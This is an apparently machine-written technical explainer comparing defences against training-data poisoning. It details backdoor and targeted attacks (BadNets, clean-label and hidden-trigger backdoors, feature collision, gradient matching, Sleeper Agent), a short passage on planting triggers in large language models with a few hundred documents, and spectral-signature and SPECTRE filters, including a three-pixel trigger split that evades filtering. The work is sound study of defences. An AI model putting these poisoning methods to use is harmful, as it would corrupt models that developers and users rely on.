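# Training-data poisoning defences compared: spectral signatures, activation clustering, deep k-NN and differentially private SGD

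## How training data is poisoned and how defences are scored

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker alters or adds a small number of training examples, called poisons, so that a machine-learning model trained on them makes a mistake the attacker has chosen. Developers scrape too many images and too much text from the web to check item by item, so an outsider can get a file into a training set by posting it online and waiting for a scraper to collect it. Researchers have developed most attacks and defences on image classifiers, often using CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as frog, ship and airplane.

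### Training and feature space

An image classifier is a function F(x, θ) that takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. The network's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest) and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. It repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker whose images are in some of the batches can therefore slightly influence the final parameters. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that examples the network classifies badly have more influence on each step.

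The network computes in layers, and the outputs of a layer's units are called its activations. The activations of a late layer, usually the last one before the output, form the feature space. Images that the network treats alike lie close together in this space, and the final layer needs only flat boundaries to separate the classes.

Developers can train such networks in several ways. Training from scratch starts from random parameters and adjusts every layer. In transfer learning, a developer takes an already trained network, freezes every layer except the last, and fits the last layer to new data. The frozen layers serve as a fixed feature extractor. A developer can also start from the trained network and adjust all its layers.

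### What the attacker can and cannot do

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts attacks by how much of the training process the attacker controls. Under full control, the attacker trains the network, for example as a cloud company that returns a sabotaged network to its customer. Under partial control, the attacker can tamper with only some of the data, and someone honest trains the network. Defences that inspect or filter the training set, or change the training algorithm, make sense only under partial control.

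*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. The attacker cannot alter the scanner or the bag's image at the checkpoint, but can alter a few training images. The changes are slight enough that a human reviewer still labels each image correctly. The trained system does well on its validation tests, and nobody notices anything wrong until the bag arrives. In the formal version, the attacker usually alters less than 1% of the training images and can change each pixel value by at most a pixel bound b, such as 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker knows the network's architecture but not its random starting parameters, the order of the batches, or the random crops and flips that the trainer applies.

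There are two common measures of how much data an attacker can poison. The poison budget is the share of the whole training set that the attacker may alter, and the poisoned fraction ρ is the share of one class's examples that are poisons. If m = 500 poisons all carry the label "frog" in CIFAR-10, the budget is 1% and ρ is 10%. These percentages can mislead, though. When Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) held the budget at 1% and changed the size of the training set in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, the attacks' success varied with no consistent trend.

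For large language models, the number of poisoned documents can matter far more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

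The finding does not hold for every behaviour an attacker might want. In a 4-billion-parameter model from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts with either 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, but on 20% when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. Each figure comes from a single training run. Gibberish may be easier to plant than other behaviours. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scraped set of some 400 million images, for about $60.

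### Backdoor attacks

A backdoor attack makes the model misclassify any input that carries a chosen trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the patch backdoor, whose trigger is a small visible pattern. Gu and colleagues pasted the pattern onto training images and gave those images the label they wanted the trigger to produce. Their street-sign network classified an ordinary stop sign correctly but classified one with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. They assumed that the attacker trains the model, but the attack needs only poisoned data. Guo and colleagues report that, in the *BadNets* experiments with handwritten digits, poisoning 10% of the training images made the trigger work more than 99% of the time and reduced accuracy on ordinary digits by 0.17%.

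Wrong labels make these poisons easier to detect. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisons. They found about 20 of the poisons, each plainly mislabelled, among the 300 images with the highest loss. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise describes wrongly labelled poisons as often the easiest for filters to detect.

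A clean-label backdoor keeps the labels correct. Pasting the trigger onto correctly labelled images is not enough to make the attack reliable. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned 25% of the images in a class, the attack passed 50% success for only one class. A network that can recognise a bird by its shape can classify it without using the patch in the corner. So they first made the birds harder to recognise, either by blending them slightly towards another class with an image generator or by adding small changes that raise another classifier's loss. The images still look like birds to a person, but the network learns the patch because it is now easier to learn than the shape. *Narcissus* (2022) later made a clean-label backdoor work by poisoning 0.05% of the training set, without knowledge of the rest of the set.

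An attacker can also keep the trigger out of the training set. In the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, each poison looks like an ordinary image of its labelled class, but in feature space it lies close to images from another class that carry the trigger, a small patch. Saha and colleagues added 100 such poisons to 800 clean images of one class and retrained only the last layer of a network. Pasting a patch that covered less than 2% of the picture onto unseen images could then reduce accuracy on them from 98% to 40%.

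### Targeted attacks and the two-level problem

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. It aims at one chosen test image, the target, which the attacker never alters. The attacker has to choose changes to the poisons so that a network which trains on them, in the ordinary way, ends up giving the target the wrong label. This is an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Write $x_t$ for the target, $y_{adv}$ for the label the attacker wants, $\Delta_i$ for the change to training image $x_i$, $L$ for the loss, and $\theta_\Delta$ for the parameters that training on the changed images produces. In the version with one target, Geiping and colleagues state the problem as

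$$\min_{\Delta}\ L\big(F(x_t,\theta_\Delta),\,y_{adv}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta_\Delta\ \text{minimises}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)\ \text{over all}\ \theta.$$

Only m of the changes may be nonzero, and none may move a pixel by more than b. The right-hand part is the victim's training on all N images, and the parameters it produces determine how well the attacker meets the goal in the left-hand part.

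Solving the two-level problem directly would mean working out how each pixel affects the result of an entire training run, which is infeasible for deep networks. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, approximated the answer by following a few training steps at a time. Geiping and colleagues estimate that it takes as much computing as 8,893 passes over the training set. Attacks that need less computing replace the two-level problem with a simpler goal.

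Feature collision is the best-known shortcut. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, take a target, say an airplane $x_t$, and a base image, say a frog $x_0$. With $f$ for the function that maps an image to its features, they compute the poison

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_0\|_2^2 .$$

The left term pulls the picture's features towards those of the airplane. The right term keeps its pixels close to the frog's, so a person labels it "frog". β sets the balance between the two terms. A last layer trained on this poison must shift its boundary until the poison falls on the frog side, which puts the nearby airplane on that side too.

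This works very well with a fixed feature extractor. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of a large network to tell dogs from fish, with one poison among 1,801 training images. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried, while average accuracy on other images fell by 0.2%. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. They note that the attack should not be expected to succeed every time in general, because the last layer here had more weights than there were training examples and so was certain to fit the poison.

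The attack fails when the other layers are also trained. When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a smaller network, its early layers changed so that the poisoned frog returned to the other frogs in feature space, while the airplane stayed where it was. The final layer's decision boundary hardly moved. A frog that looks like an airplane in feature space exploits a flaw in the feature extractor, and training on that frog with its correct label repairs the flaw. To counter this, they overlaid a copy of the target at 30% opacity on each of 50 different base images. Success rose to about 60%, though the network had still started from trained parameters.

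The convex polytope attack surrounds the target. Instead of placing each frog on top of the airplane, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, place several frogs around it, so that the airplane's features are a weighted average of theirs:

$$f(x_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j\,f(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{m}c_j=1.$$

They prove that this condition holds exactly when every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "frog" must also label the target "frog". The region a linear classifier assigns to a class is convex, so if it contains all the poisons, it also contains a target that lies between them. The poisons can also lie farther from the target than in a feature collision, which helps when the attacker does not know the victim's exact network. But the proof covers only the last layer and assumes the features are fixed.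 When the victim trained all layers, poisons built on last-layer features almost never succeeded. Zhu and colleagues raised the success rate above 60% against most architectures they had prepared for by surrounding the target in several layers at once, again with a victim that started from trained parameters.

These attacks are even harder to carry out when the victim trains from scratch, because the attacker computes the poisons in a feature space that the victim's network does not yet have. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the attacks under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1%, a pixel bound of 8 and randomly drawn targets. The table compares the results with the group's reconstructions of the original experiments.

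| Attack | Original kind of experiment | Common test, fixed extractor | Common test, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 2.67% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

Much of the fall in attack success rates occurs before models are trained from scratch. Some original experiments used visibly distorted images, omitted random crops and flips, or retrained on the same data used to train the feature extractor. Turner and colleagues built the clean-label backdoor for training from scratch, but it collapses in the common test, probably in good part because the pixel bound there also limits the patch on the training images. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) also report in *Sleeper Agent* that the hidden-trigger backdoor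 fails when the model is trained from scratch. Of the attacks in the table, only gradient matching, from *Witches' Brew*, keeps a substantial success rate in that setting. Its poisons imitate the training gradient of a mislabelled target.

### Scoring a defence

Poison success is the share of attack attempts in which the target receives the attacker's label. For a backdoor, it is the share of test images from other classes that receive the attacker's label once they carry the trigger. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test images. A filter defence flags suspicious training examples, removes or relabels them, and trains on the rest. It is also scored on the share of poisons and the share of clean examples it removes.

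A high share of poisons removed can accompany a failed defence. Suppose a filter removes 450 of 500 poisons from CIFAR-10 and only 1% of the clean images. It has removed 90% of the poisons, and 50 remain. Shafahi and colleagues needed no more than 50 for their 60% success with all layers training, and only one with a fixed extractor. Measured results show the same gap. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried a standard outlier detector that removed 114 of 510 convex-polytope poisons and stopped 29.9% of the attacks. Deleting a random tenth of the data removed only 47 poisons and stopped 33.2%. (They counted only attacks that had worked against an undefended network, so their rates are not simply the reverse of poison success elsewhere.)

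Poison success means little unless clean accuracy is reported too. If a defence left the network guessing at random among ten classes, the target would receive the attacker's label one time in ten. A poison success of 10% looks excellent next to an undefended 90%, but clean accuracy would also be 10%. Adversarial training, which trains on images altered to raise the loss, is a milder real case. In tests by Peri and colleagues, it stopped 98.6% of the convex-polytope attacks but lowered test accuracy from 94% to 85%.

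Many of these percentages rest on few trials, because each trial requires retraining a network. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 trials and about 11 with 20, so small differences between defences are often indistinguishable from chance.

A defence's score also depends on whether the attacker prepared for it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the poison with the defence in mind. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of gradient matching against networks trained on averages of four images. Poison success was 5% when the attacker ignored the defence and 55% when the attacker prepared for it, a gap too wide to be chance with 20 trials each. A score against an unprepared attacker is therefore a best case for the defender.

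Defenders have taken three approaches. The first is to try to find the poisons in feature space and filter them out. Tran, Li and Mądry proposed spectral signatures for this in 2018, Chen and colleagues proposed activation clustering the same year, and Peri and colleagues proposed deep k-NN in 2019. The second is to leave the poisons in place and limit how much any single example can change the model. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) does this by clipping gradients and adding random noise to them. Abadi and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to protect privacy, and Ma and colleagues argued for differential privacy as a poisoning defence in 2019. Borgnia and colleagues proposed the third, data augmentation, which trains the network on mixed or cut-up images so that few poisons reach it intact.

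## How gradient matching poisons a model

Feature collision depends on a particular feature space, which changes when the model is trained from scratch. Gradient matching avoids this weakness by using training gradients with respect to the parameters of every layer.

### Imitating a mislabelled image

If the attacker in the luggage example could put anything into the training set, the simplest attack would be to add a photograph of the bag labelled "safe". Deep networks can fit almost any label, so the trained network would very probably learn this one. But a reviewer who checked the labels could spot it, and a clean-label attack doesn't allow wrong labels.

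The mislabelled photograph affects training only through the push that its gradient gives the parameters. If other images together gave the same push, the network would change in the same way without ever training on the bag. Geiping and colleagues make such images by slightly altering correctly labelled ones. Write $g_t$ for the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce and $g_p$ for the sum of the gradients of the m poisons:

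$$g_t(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_t,\theta),y_{adv}\big),\qquad g_p(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

Ideally, the average poison gradient, $g_p/m$, would equal $g_t$ at every θ that training passes through. Every step that lowered the loss on the poisons would then also lower it on the mislabelled target. All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target.

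### Why direction matters more than length

Small pixel changes cannot achieve that ideal. The length of a gradient varies dramatically between stages of training, while the poisons are finished pictures that stay the same throughout. Geiping and colleagues therefore match only the direction. They choose the changes Δ to minimise

$$B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

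The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the two lengths removes the effect of length, which can be ignored because any step in roughly the right direction lowers the target's loss, provided it is not too long.

In tests on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, matching only the gradient's direction gave a poison success of 91%, compared with 61% for matching both direction and length. In much narrower versions of ResNet-18, however, matching both worked better.

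The attacker computes B at a single θ, taken from a network already trained on clean data, and adjusts only the poisons, so the attack needs little compute. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, in less than four GPU-hours. They estimate that the earlier attack MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days.

The victim's random crops and flips can disrupt the gradient match. The attack succeeded every time when neither side used them, but only 32.5% of the time when the victim alone did. When the attacker applied similar crops and flips while making the poisons, the success rate rose to 91%.

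### A two-dimensional example

In a toy network with only two parameters, every gradient is a two-dimensional vector. At the current θ, the mislabelled target's gradient is (10, 0). The attacker can alter four images, and the pixel bound lets each alteration move that image's gradient by one unit.

| Image | Gradient before | Gradient after | Cosine with the target's gradient, after |
|---|---|---|---|
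| A | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | 0.32 |
| B | (0, −3) | (1, −3) | 0.32 |
| C | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 0.45 |
| D | (0, −2) | (1, −2) | 0.45 |
| Sum | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 |

Each poison's gradient still points mostly up or down, and none is much longer than before. The vertical parts cancel, and the small horizontal parts add up to a vector in exactly the same direction as the target's gradient. B is therefore 0, even though the sum has length 4 and the target's gradient has length 10. No single gradient looks unusual, which is a problem for both filters and DP-SGD.

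The rest of the training set is clean data, which usually works against the attacker. In this example, its gradients sum to (−2, 1). Without the poisons, a descent step of size 0.01 moves the parameters by (0.02, −0.01) and raises the loss on the mislabelled target by about 0.2. With the poisons, the total gradient is (2, 1), the step is (−0.02, −0.01), and the same loss falls by about 0.2. The poisons only had to bring the total gradient to within 90 degrees of the target's, not outweigh the clean data in every direction.

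### What the descent condition guarantees

Proposition 1 in *Witches' Brew* generalises this argument for plain gradient descent on the whole training set. It assumes that the adversarial loss (the loss on the target with the attacker's label) has a lower limit and a gradient that does not change too abruptly. Each training step then lowers the adversarial loss if the step is short enough. The limit on step length grows with the cosine between the training gradient and the target's gradient at that point, and with the length of the target's gradient relative to the training gradient. (The printed proposition inverts this last ratio, but its proof has it correct.) If the two gradients are 90 degrees or more apart, no step is short enough.

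The second half of the proposition concerns the whole training run. If the step condition holds and the cosine stays above a fixed positive number from some point on, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero. Geiping and colleagues call this constant alignment their strongest assumption. The attacker arranges the alignment at one θ, but the victim starts from random parameters and passes through many thousands of other values of θ.

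There is some reason to expect the alignment to carry over. With no pixel bound, the best poison would be a copy of the target, whose gradient matches at every θ. A bounded poison is a partial version of that copy. Geiping and colleagues also measured the alignment while training a clean and a poisoned ResNet-18. The cosine was positive in both networks early in training, but later turned negative in the clean one and stayed positive in the poisoned one.

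These measurements are averages over each full pass through the data, which is weaker than what the proposition assumes. With batches of 128 images and a budget of 1%, more than a quarter of batches contain no poison, so alignment at every step is unlikely. A gradient of zero also doesn't mean that the adversarial loss is low, since a loss can level off at a high value. The proposition explains how ordinary training can help the attacker, but the evidence that it usually does comes from experiments.

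### How often the attack works

For their main tests, Geiping and colleagues drew ten cases at random from CIFAR-10. Each case had its own target, a label the attacker wanted the model to give that target, and 500 images to poison, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 16. They made one set of poisons per case and trained eight new ResNet-18 networks on it from different random starts. The poisoning succeeded 90% of the time on average, with a standard error of about 4 points.

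In the same framework, the feature-collision objective succeeded in one network in 80 (1.25%). MetaPoison, run in its own full framework, reached 42.5%. Feature collision reached 52.5%, compared with 86% for gradient matching, in a six-layer network with the pixel bound doubled to 32. Clean accuracy was about 92% with or without the poisons, typically differing by 0.1 points.

The success rate depends heavily on the pixel bound and the length of training. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 45% on ResNet-18 at a bound of 8, and Geiping and colleagues raised this to 55% by making the poisons on four networks at once. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (*Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, 2022) trained on the same poisoned datasets for different lengths of time and found that longer training helps the attacker. Han, Atefi and colleagues (*SAGE*, 2026) found higher rates still in the most recent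 retest. All the figures below are for ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1% and no defence.

| Test | Passes over the data | Pixel bound | Cases | Poison success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 40 | 8 | 100 | 25% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 200 | 8 | 100 | 45% |
| Han and colleagues | 200 | 8 | 20 | 75% |
| Geiping and colleagues | 40 | 16 | 10, with 8 networks each | 90% |
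| Yang and colleagues | 40 | 16 | 20 | 90% |
| Han and colleagues | 200 | 16 | 20 | 95% |
| Han and colleagues | 200 | 22 | 20 | 100% |

The gap between 45% and 75% at the same bound and training length is probably too large to be chance alone, even with only 20 cases in the later test. The 20 targets may have been easier than average. A defence that reduces poison success to 10% has achieved much more if the undefended rate was 75% than if it was 25%, so both rates have to come from the same experiment.

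The attack is weaker when the victim uses a different architecture from the one the attacker used to make the poisons. The benchmark's 26% average success rate combines 45% on ResNet-18, for which the attacker made the poisons, with 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. An attacker who is unsure of the victim's architecture can make the poisons using several. When Geiping and colleagues did this with two networks of each architecture, success rose to 35% on VGG11 and was still 49% on ResNet-18.

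Gradient matching also works on larger datasets. On ImageNet, a budget of 0.05%, or about 640 images, with a pixel bound of 8 misled a ResNet-18 in eight of ten cases, each tested with one training run. The attack still succeeded in three of five ImageNet runs when a random 70% of the training data, poisons included, was missing. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 32, to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a network whose design the customer cannot see. In five training runs on a single case, the attacker's label was the network's top prediction once and among its top five every time.

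### Some targets are much harder than others

An average success rate of 90% or 45% can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 airplane images from the CIFAR-10 test set, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for every image. They trained eight networks for each of the 900 image-label combinations. Average success was 79%. The attack worked every time for 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

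How consistently clean networks classify an image partly predicts whether an attack on it will succeed. Researchers trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each test image received its correct label throughout training. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against the 50 images classified most consistently and 94% of the time against the 50 classified least consistently. The latter are probably closer to a decision boundary, so a smaller change to the model is enough to misclassify them. The 94% may be somewhat inflated, because a clean network already gives a few of these images the attacker's label.

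The difference in attack success between the most and least consistently classified images grows as the poisoning budget shrinks. For dogs, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against both groups with a budget of 1%. With a budget of 0.1%, it succeeded 26% of the time against the most consistently classified dogs and 66% of the time against the least. Consistency did not predict the attack's success on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, probably because the networks had not learned the classes well enough.

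An attacker may also need the exact image that the system will see. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target images left to right, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 40%. They did not run this test on gradient matching, so it is unclear how well gradient matching would work on a bag photographed from a new angle.

### Several targets at once

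Gradient matching is much less effective when the same poisons must serve several targets. With a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, Geiping and colleagues measured 90% success for one target, 65% for two and 36% for four. Splitting the budget explains part of this drop, but adding more poisons does not fully reverse it. With a budget of 1% per target, success was 65% for four targets, 44% for five and 31% for six. The targets were unrelated images, so their gradients had little in common for the poisons to match.

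*Sleeper Agent* (Souri et al.) adapts gradient matching to create a hidden-trigger backdoor that works when the victim trains from scratch. It replaces the single target's gradient with an average over many images of one class, all carrying the same patch. With 1% of the training data poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16, the victim's model assigned the attacker's label to 85% of unseen test images from that class when they carried the patch.

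The extension needed two changes. Souri and colleagues poisoned the images with the largest gradients instead of a random selection, and they retrained the attacker's network several times on the unfinished poisons. They retrained it because the victim's network changes as it learns from the poisons, and poisons made on a network that has seen only clean data can fit that network too closely.

### Few poisons do most of the work

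Real poisons do not contribute equally, unlike the four in the two-dimensional example. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of the 500 poisons to find the smallest group that could make the attack succeed on its own. When the victim trained from scratch, this group contained about 8% of the poisons, or 40 images. The other 460 could not make the attack succeed without them. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a ResNet-18 gradient has millions of dimensions, and small pixel changes can bring the gradients of only a few randomly chosen images close enough to the target's.

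If most randomly chosen images make weak poisons, an attacker who chooses better ones should need far fewer. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*. They used an image generator to create starting images that look like the chosen class and whose gradients are already slightly aligned with the target's. They then applied gradient matching and kept the best results. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16, ordinary gradient matching never succeeded with 25 poisons and succeeded 20% of the time with 50. Starting from generated images raised these rates to 30% and 70%. On ImageNet, it raised the success rate with 100 poisons, about 0.008% of the data, from 20% to 80%.

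The generated images also look correctly labelled. Human annotators gave the expected label to 96.8% of them before the final pixel changes, compared with 93% of natural CIFAR-10 images. The method takes more work than ordinary gradient matching because the attacker has to train an image generator on all or most of the victim's dataset and make many more poisons than the attack uses. It also remains weak against architectures other than the one used to make the poisons. With 100 poisons made on a ResNet-18, it succeeded against MobileNetV2 about 14% of the time, up from zero for the ordinary attack.

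## Filtering by spectral signatures

A backdoor works only if the network learns to rely on the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that this reliance makes the poisoned images detectable, because it separates them in feature space from the clean images in their class.

### Why a backdoor leaves a trace

Suppose an attacker puts one brown pixel on some photographs of cars and labels them "cat". Nothing else in these pictures suggests a cat, so the network has to use the pixel to fit the labels. Training strengthens the network's response to the pixel, which by the late layers can matter as much as ears and whiskers. The marked cars form a group in feature space whose average differs from that of the real cats.

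The difference is too small to find in the images themselves. Tran and colleagues' filter failed on raw pixels, even without the random crops and flips that move the trigger around. In feature space, 500 poisons stood out clearly from 5,000 clean images along the direction in which the features of the whole class varied most. Projecting the features onto a random direction did not separate the two groups, and the lengths of their feature vectors overlapped substantially.

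The attacker needs the network to respond to the trigger enough for the backdoor to work, but a stronger response makes the poisoned examples easier to find.

### The algorithm

The defender needs no trusted data and does not have to know the trigger or the class it produces. The filter has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, poisons included.
2. For each class, run its n training images through the network and record their features f(x_i) from a late layer.
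3. Subtract the class's average features, $\bar f$, from those of each image.
4. Put the results in a matrix with one row per image, and compute its top right singular vector, v. This is the unit vector along which the features vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared projection onto v:
$$\tau_i=\big((f(x_i)-\bar f)\cdot v\big)^2.$$
6. Remove the 1.5m highest-scoring images from every class, where m is the assumed number of poisons. Then train a new network from scratch on the rest.

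The extra half in 1.5m is a safety margin, since some clean images will score higher than some poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues used features from the second-to-last block of a ResNet because that layer exposed the most poisoned images on average. Several other late layers also worked.

### The separation lemma

Tran and colleagues prove that the filter's direction separates the two groups if their averages are far enough apart. Let Δ be the difference between the average clean features and the average poison features. Let σ² be the most that either group varies in any direction, and let ρ be the poisoned fraction of the class. The condition is

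$$\|\Delta\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\rho}.$$

There is then a threshold along v such that less than a fraction ρ of the clean images lie beyond it and less than a fraction ρ of the poisoned images lie within it.

The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class, which describes how much its features vary in each direction. With Σ_c for the covariance of the clean features and Σ_p for that of the poisons, it is

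$$\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma_c+\rho\,\Sigma_p+\rho(1-\rho)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The first two terms together contribute at most σ² in any direction. The last term comes entirely from the gap between the averages. It adds ρ(1−ρ)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line that joins them and nothing at right angles to it. If this addition is large enough, the direction of greatest variance has to lie close to that line. More exactly,

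$$(v\cdot\Delta)^2\ \ge\ \|\Delta\|^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

The rest follows from Chebyshev's inequality: along any direction, at most a fraction σ²/t² of a group lies more than t from the group's average.

For ρ = 5%, the lemma requires the clean and poison averages to be √120 σ apart, or about 11σ. The poisons then add 5.7σ² to the variance along the line between the two averages, and the averages are at least 9.95σ apart along v. The filter measures distance from the average of the whole class, which lies 0.50σ from the clean average and 9.45σ from the poison average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 5% of each group lies more than 4.47σ from its own average. Therefore, at least 95% of the clean images lie within 4.97σ of the class average, and at least 95% of the poisons lie farther away than that.

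For ρ = 10%, the required distance falls to about 7.7σ, because a larger group has more effect on the variance. For ρ = 1%, it is more than 24σ. The steps above actually need about 8.6σ, not 7.7σ, when ρ = 10%. Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary, and their version for finite samples replaces the 6 with a 10.

The lemma does not guarantee that filtering removes every poison. With 250 poisons among 5,000 clean images, up to 238 clean images could lie beyond the threshold and outscore the poisons, so removing the 375 highest-scoring images is only certain to remove 137 poisons. Filtering usually does better than this worst case on real features, but only experiments can show this.

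The lemma does not guarantee that the filter will detect poisons that hardly move the average. If the poisons make up 10% of a class and their average is 1σ from the clean one, they add only 0.09σ² to the variance. The top direction will then usually reflect some natural difference within the class, such as light and dark backgrounds. The filter will remove the most extreme clean images along that direction, and will catch poisons only if they are extreme in the same way. This limitation matters for gradient matching because its poisons carry no common trigger for the network to amplify.

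### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on backdoors whose trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L. They added either 250 or 500 mislabelled poisons to the 5,000 clean images of one class, which they call 5% and 10% poisoning. (As shares of the enlarged class, these are 4.8% and 9.1%.)

Without a defence, the attacks using 250 poisons succeeded between 74% and 99.8% of the time. One pass of the filter left between 0 and 57 of the 250 poisons, and left none in nine of the 18 attacks. After retraining, the trigger worked at most 1.5 percentage points more often than on a network trained on clean data. When the attacks used 500 poisons, the filter left at most seven. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 93.1%, about the same as the clean-trained network's 92.7%.

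The filter left the most poisons when the backdoor was weakest. It missed 57 poisons in the attack with the lowest undefended success rate, 74%, and 24, the next most, in an attack with a rate of 83%. This fits the argument that the network has to amplify a trigger before the filter can find it. The 57 remaining poisons did little harm, with a final success rate of 2%, but that many might be enough for a more efficient attack.

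A varied class should be harder to filter, because a larger σ raises the distance the lemma requires. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged the cats and dogs into one class called "pets". In some attacks they poisoned this class with marked cars, and in others they added marked pets to the car class. The filter left no poisons among the pets and at most six among the cars. Poison success fell from at least 90% to at most 0.3%. But cats and dogs are fairly similar, so this is a mild test of how much variety the method can handle.

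### The cost of guessing

A defender doesn't know how many training examples are poisoned and has to guess. Guessing too low leaves poisons in the training set, and guessing too high discards clean data. Tran and colleagues used the actual number of poisons to decide how many examples to remove, so their results show how the defence performs under favourable conditions.

Even with a correct guess, the filter discards many clean images, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose and has to filter all ten. With m = 250, it removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. With m = 500, it removes 7,500.

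The spectral signatures filter removes the same number of images even if none are poisoned. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) presents a rival defence and compares it with spectral signatures. On an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, spectral signatures flagged 15% of the images, and accuracy after retraining fell from 94.1% to 91.3%. On a dataset of German traffic signs, they flagged 39%, and accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.8%. Accuracy may fall mostly on unusual inputs, because the filter removes the most extreme images in each class.

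### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the original filter fails against smaller attacks. They repeated the single-pixel experiment, with trucks labelled "deer". The filter removed 471 of 500 poisoned images, but only 103 of 250 and none of 125. In the original experiments, it had removed at least 193 of 250.

They also made the backdoor harder to detect by splitting the poisons into three groups, each with a different pixel as its trigger. At test time, the attacker puts all three pixels on the image. Each group shifts the features in its own direction, so no single direction reveals all the poisons. The table gives poison success for both versions of the attack, before and after each filter.

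| Trigger | Poisons | No defence | Removed by spectral signatures | Success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 147 | 97% | 486 | 0% |
| Three pixels | 250 | 91% | 0 | 37% | 241 | 0% |
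| Three pixels | 125 | 62% | 0 | 35% | 122 | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the runs vary a lot. In three rows, spectral signatures removed no poisons, yet attack success rose by 20 points in one and fell by 54 and 27 points in the other two. SPECTRE's results are too consistent to be explained by this variation.

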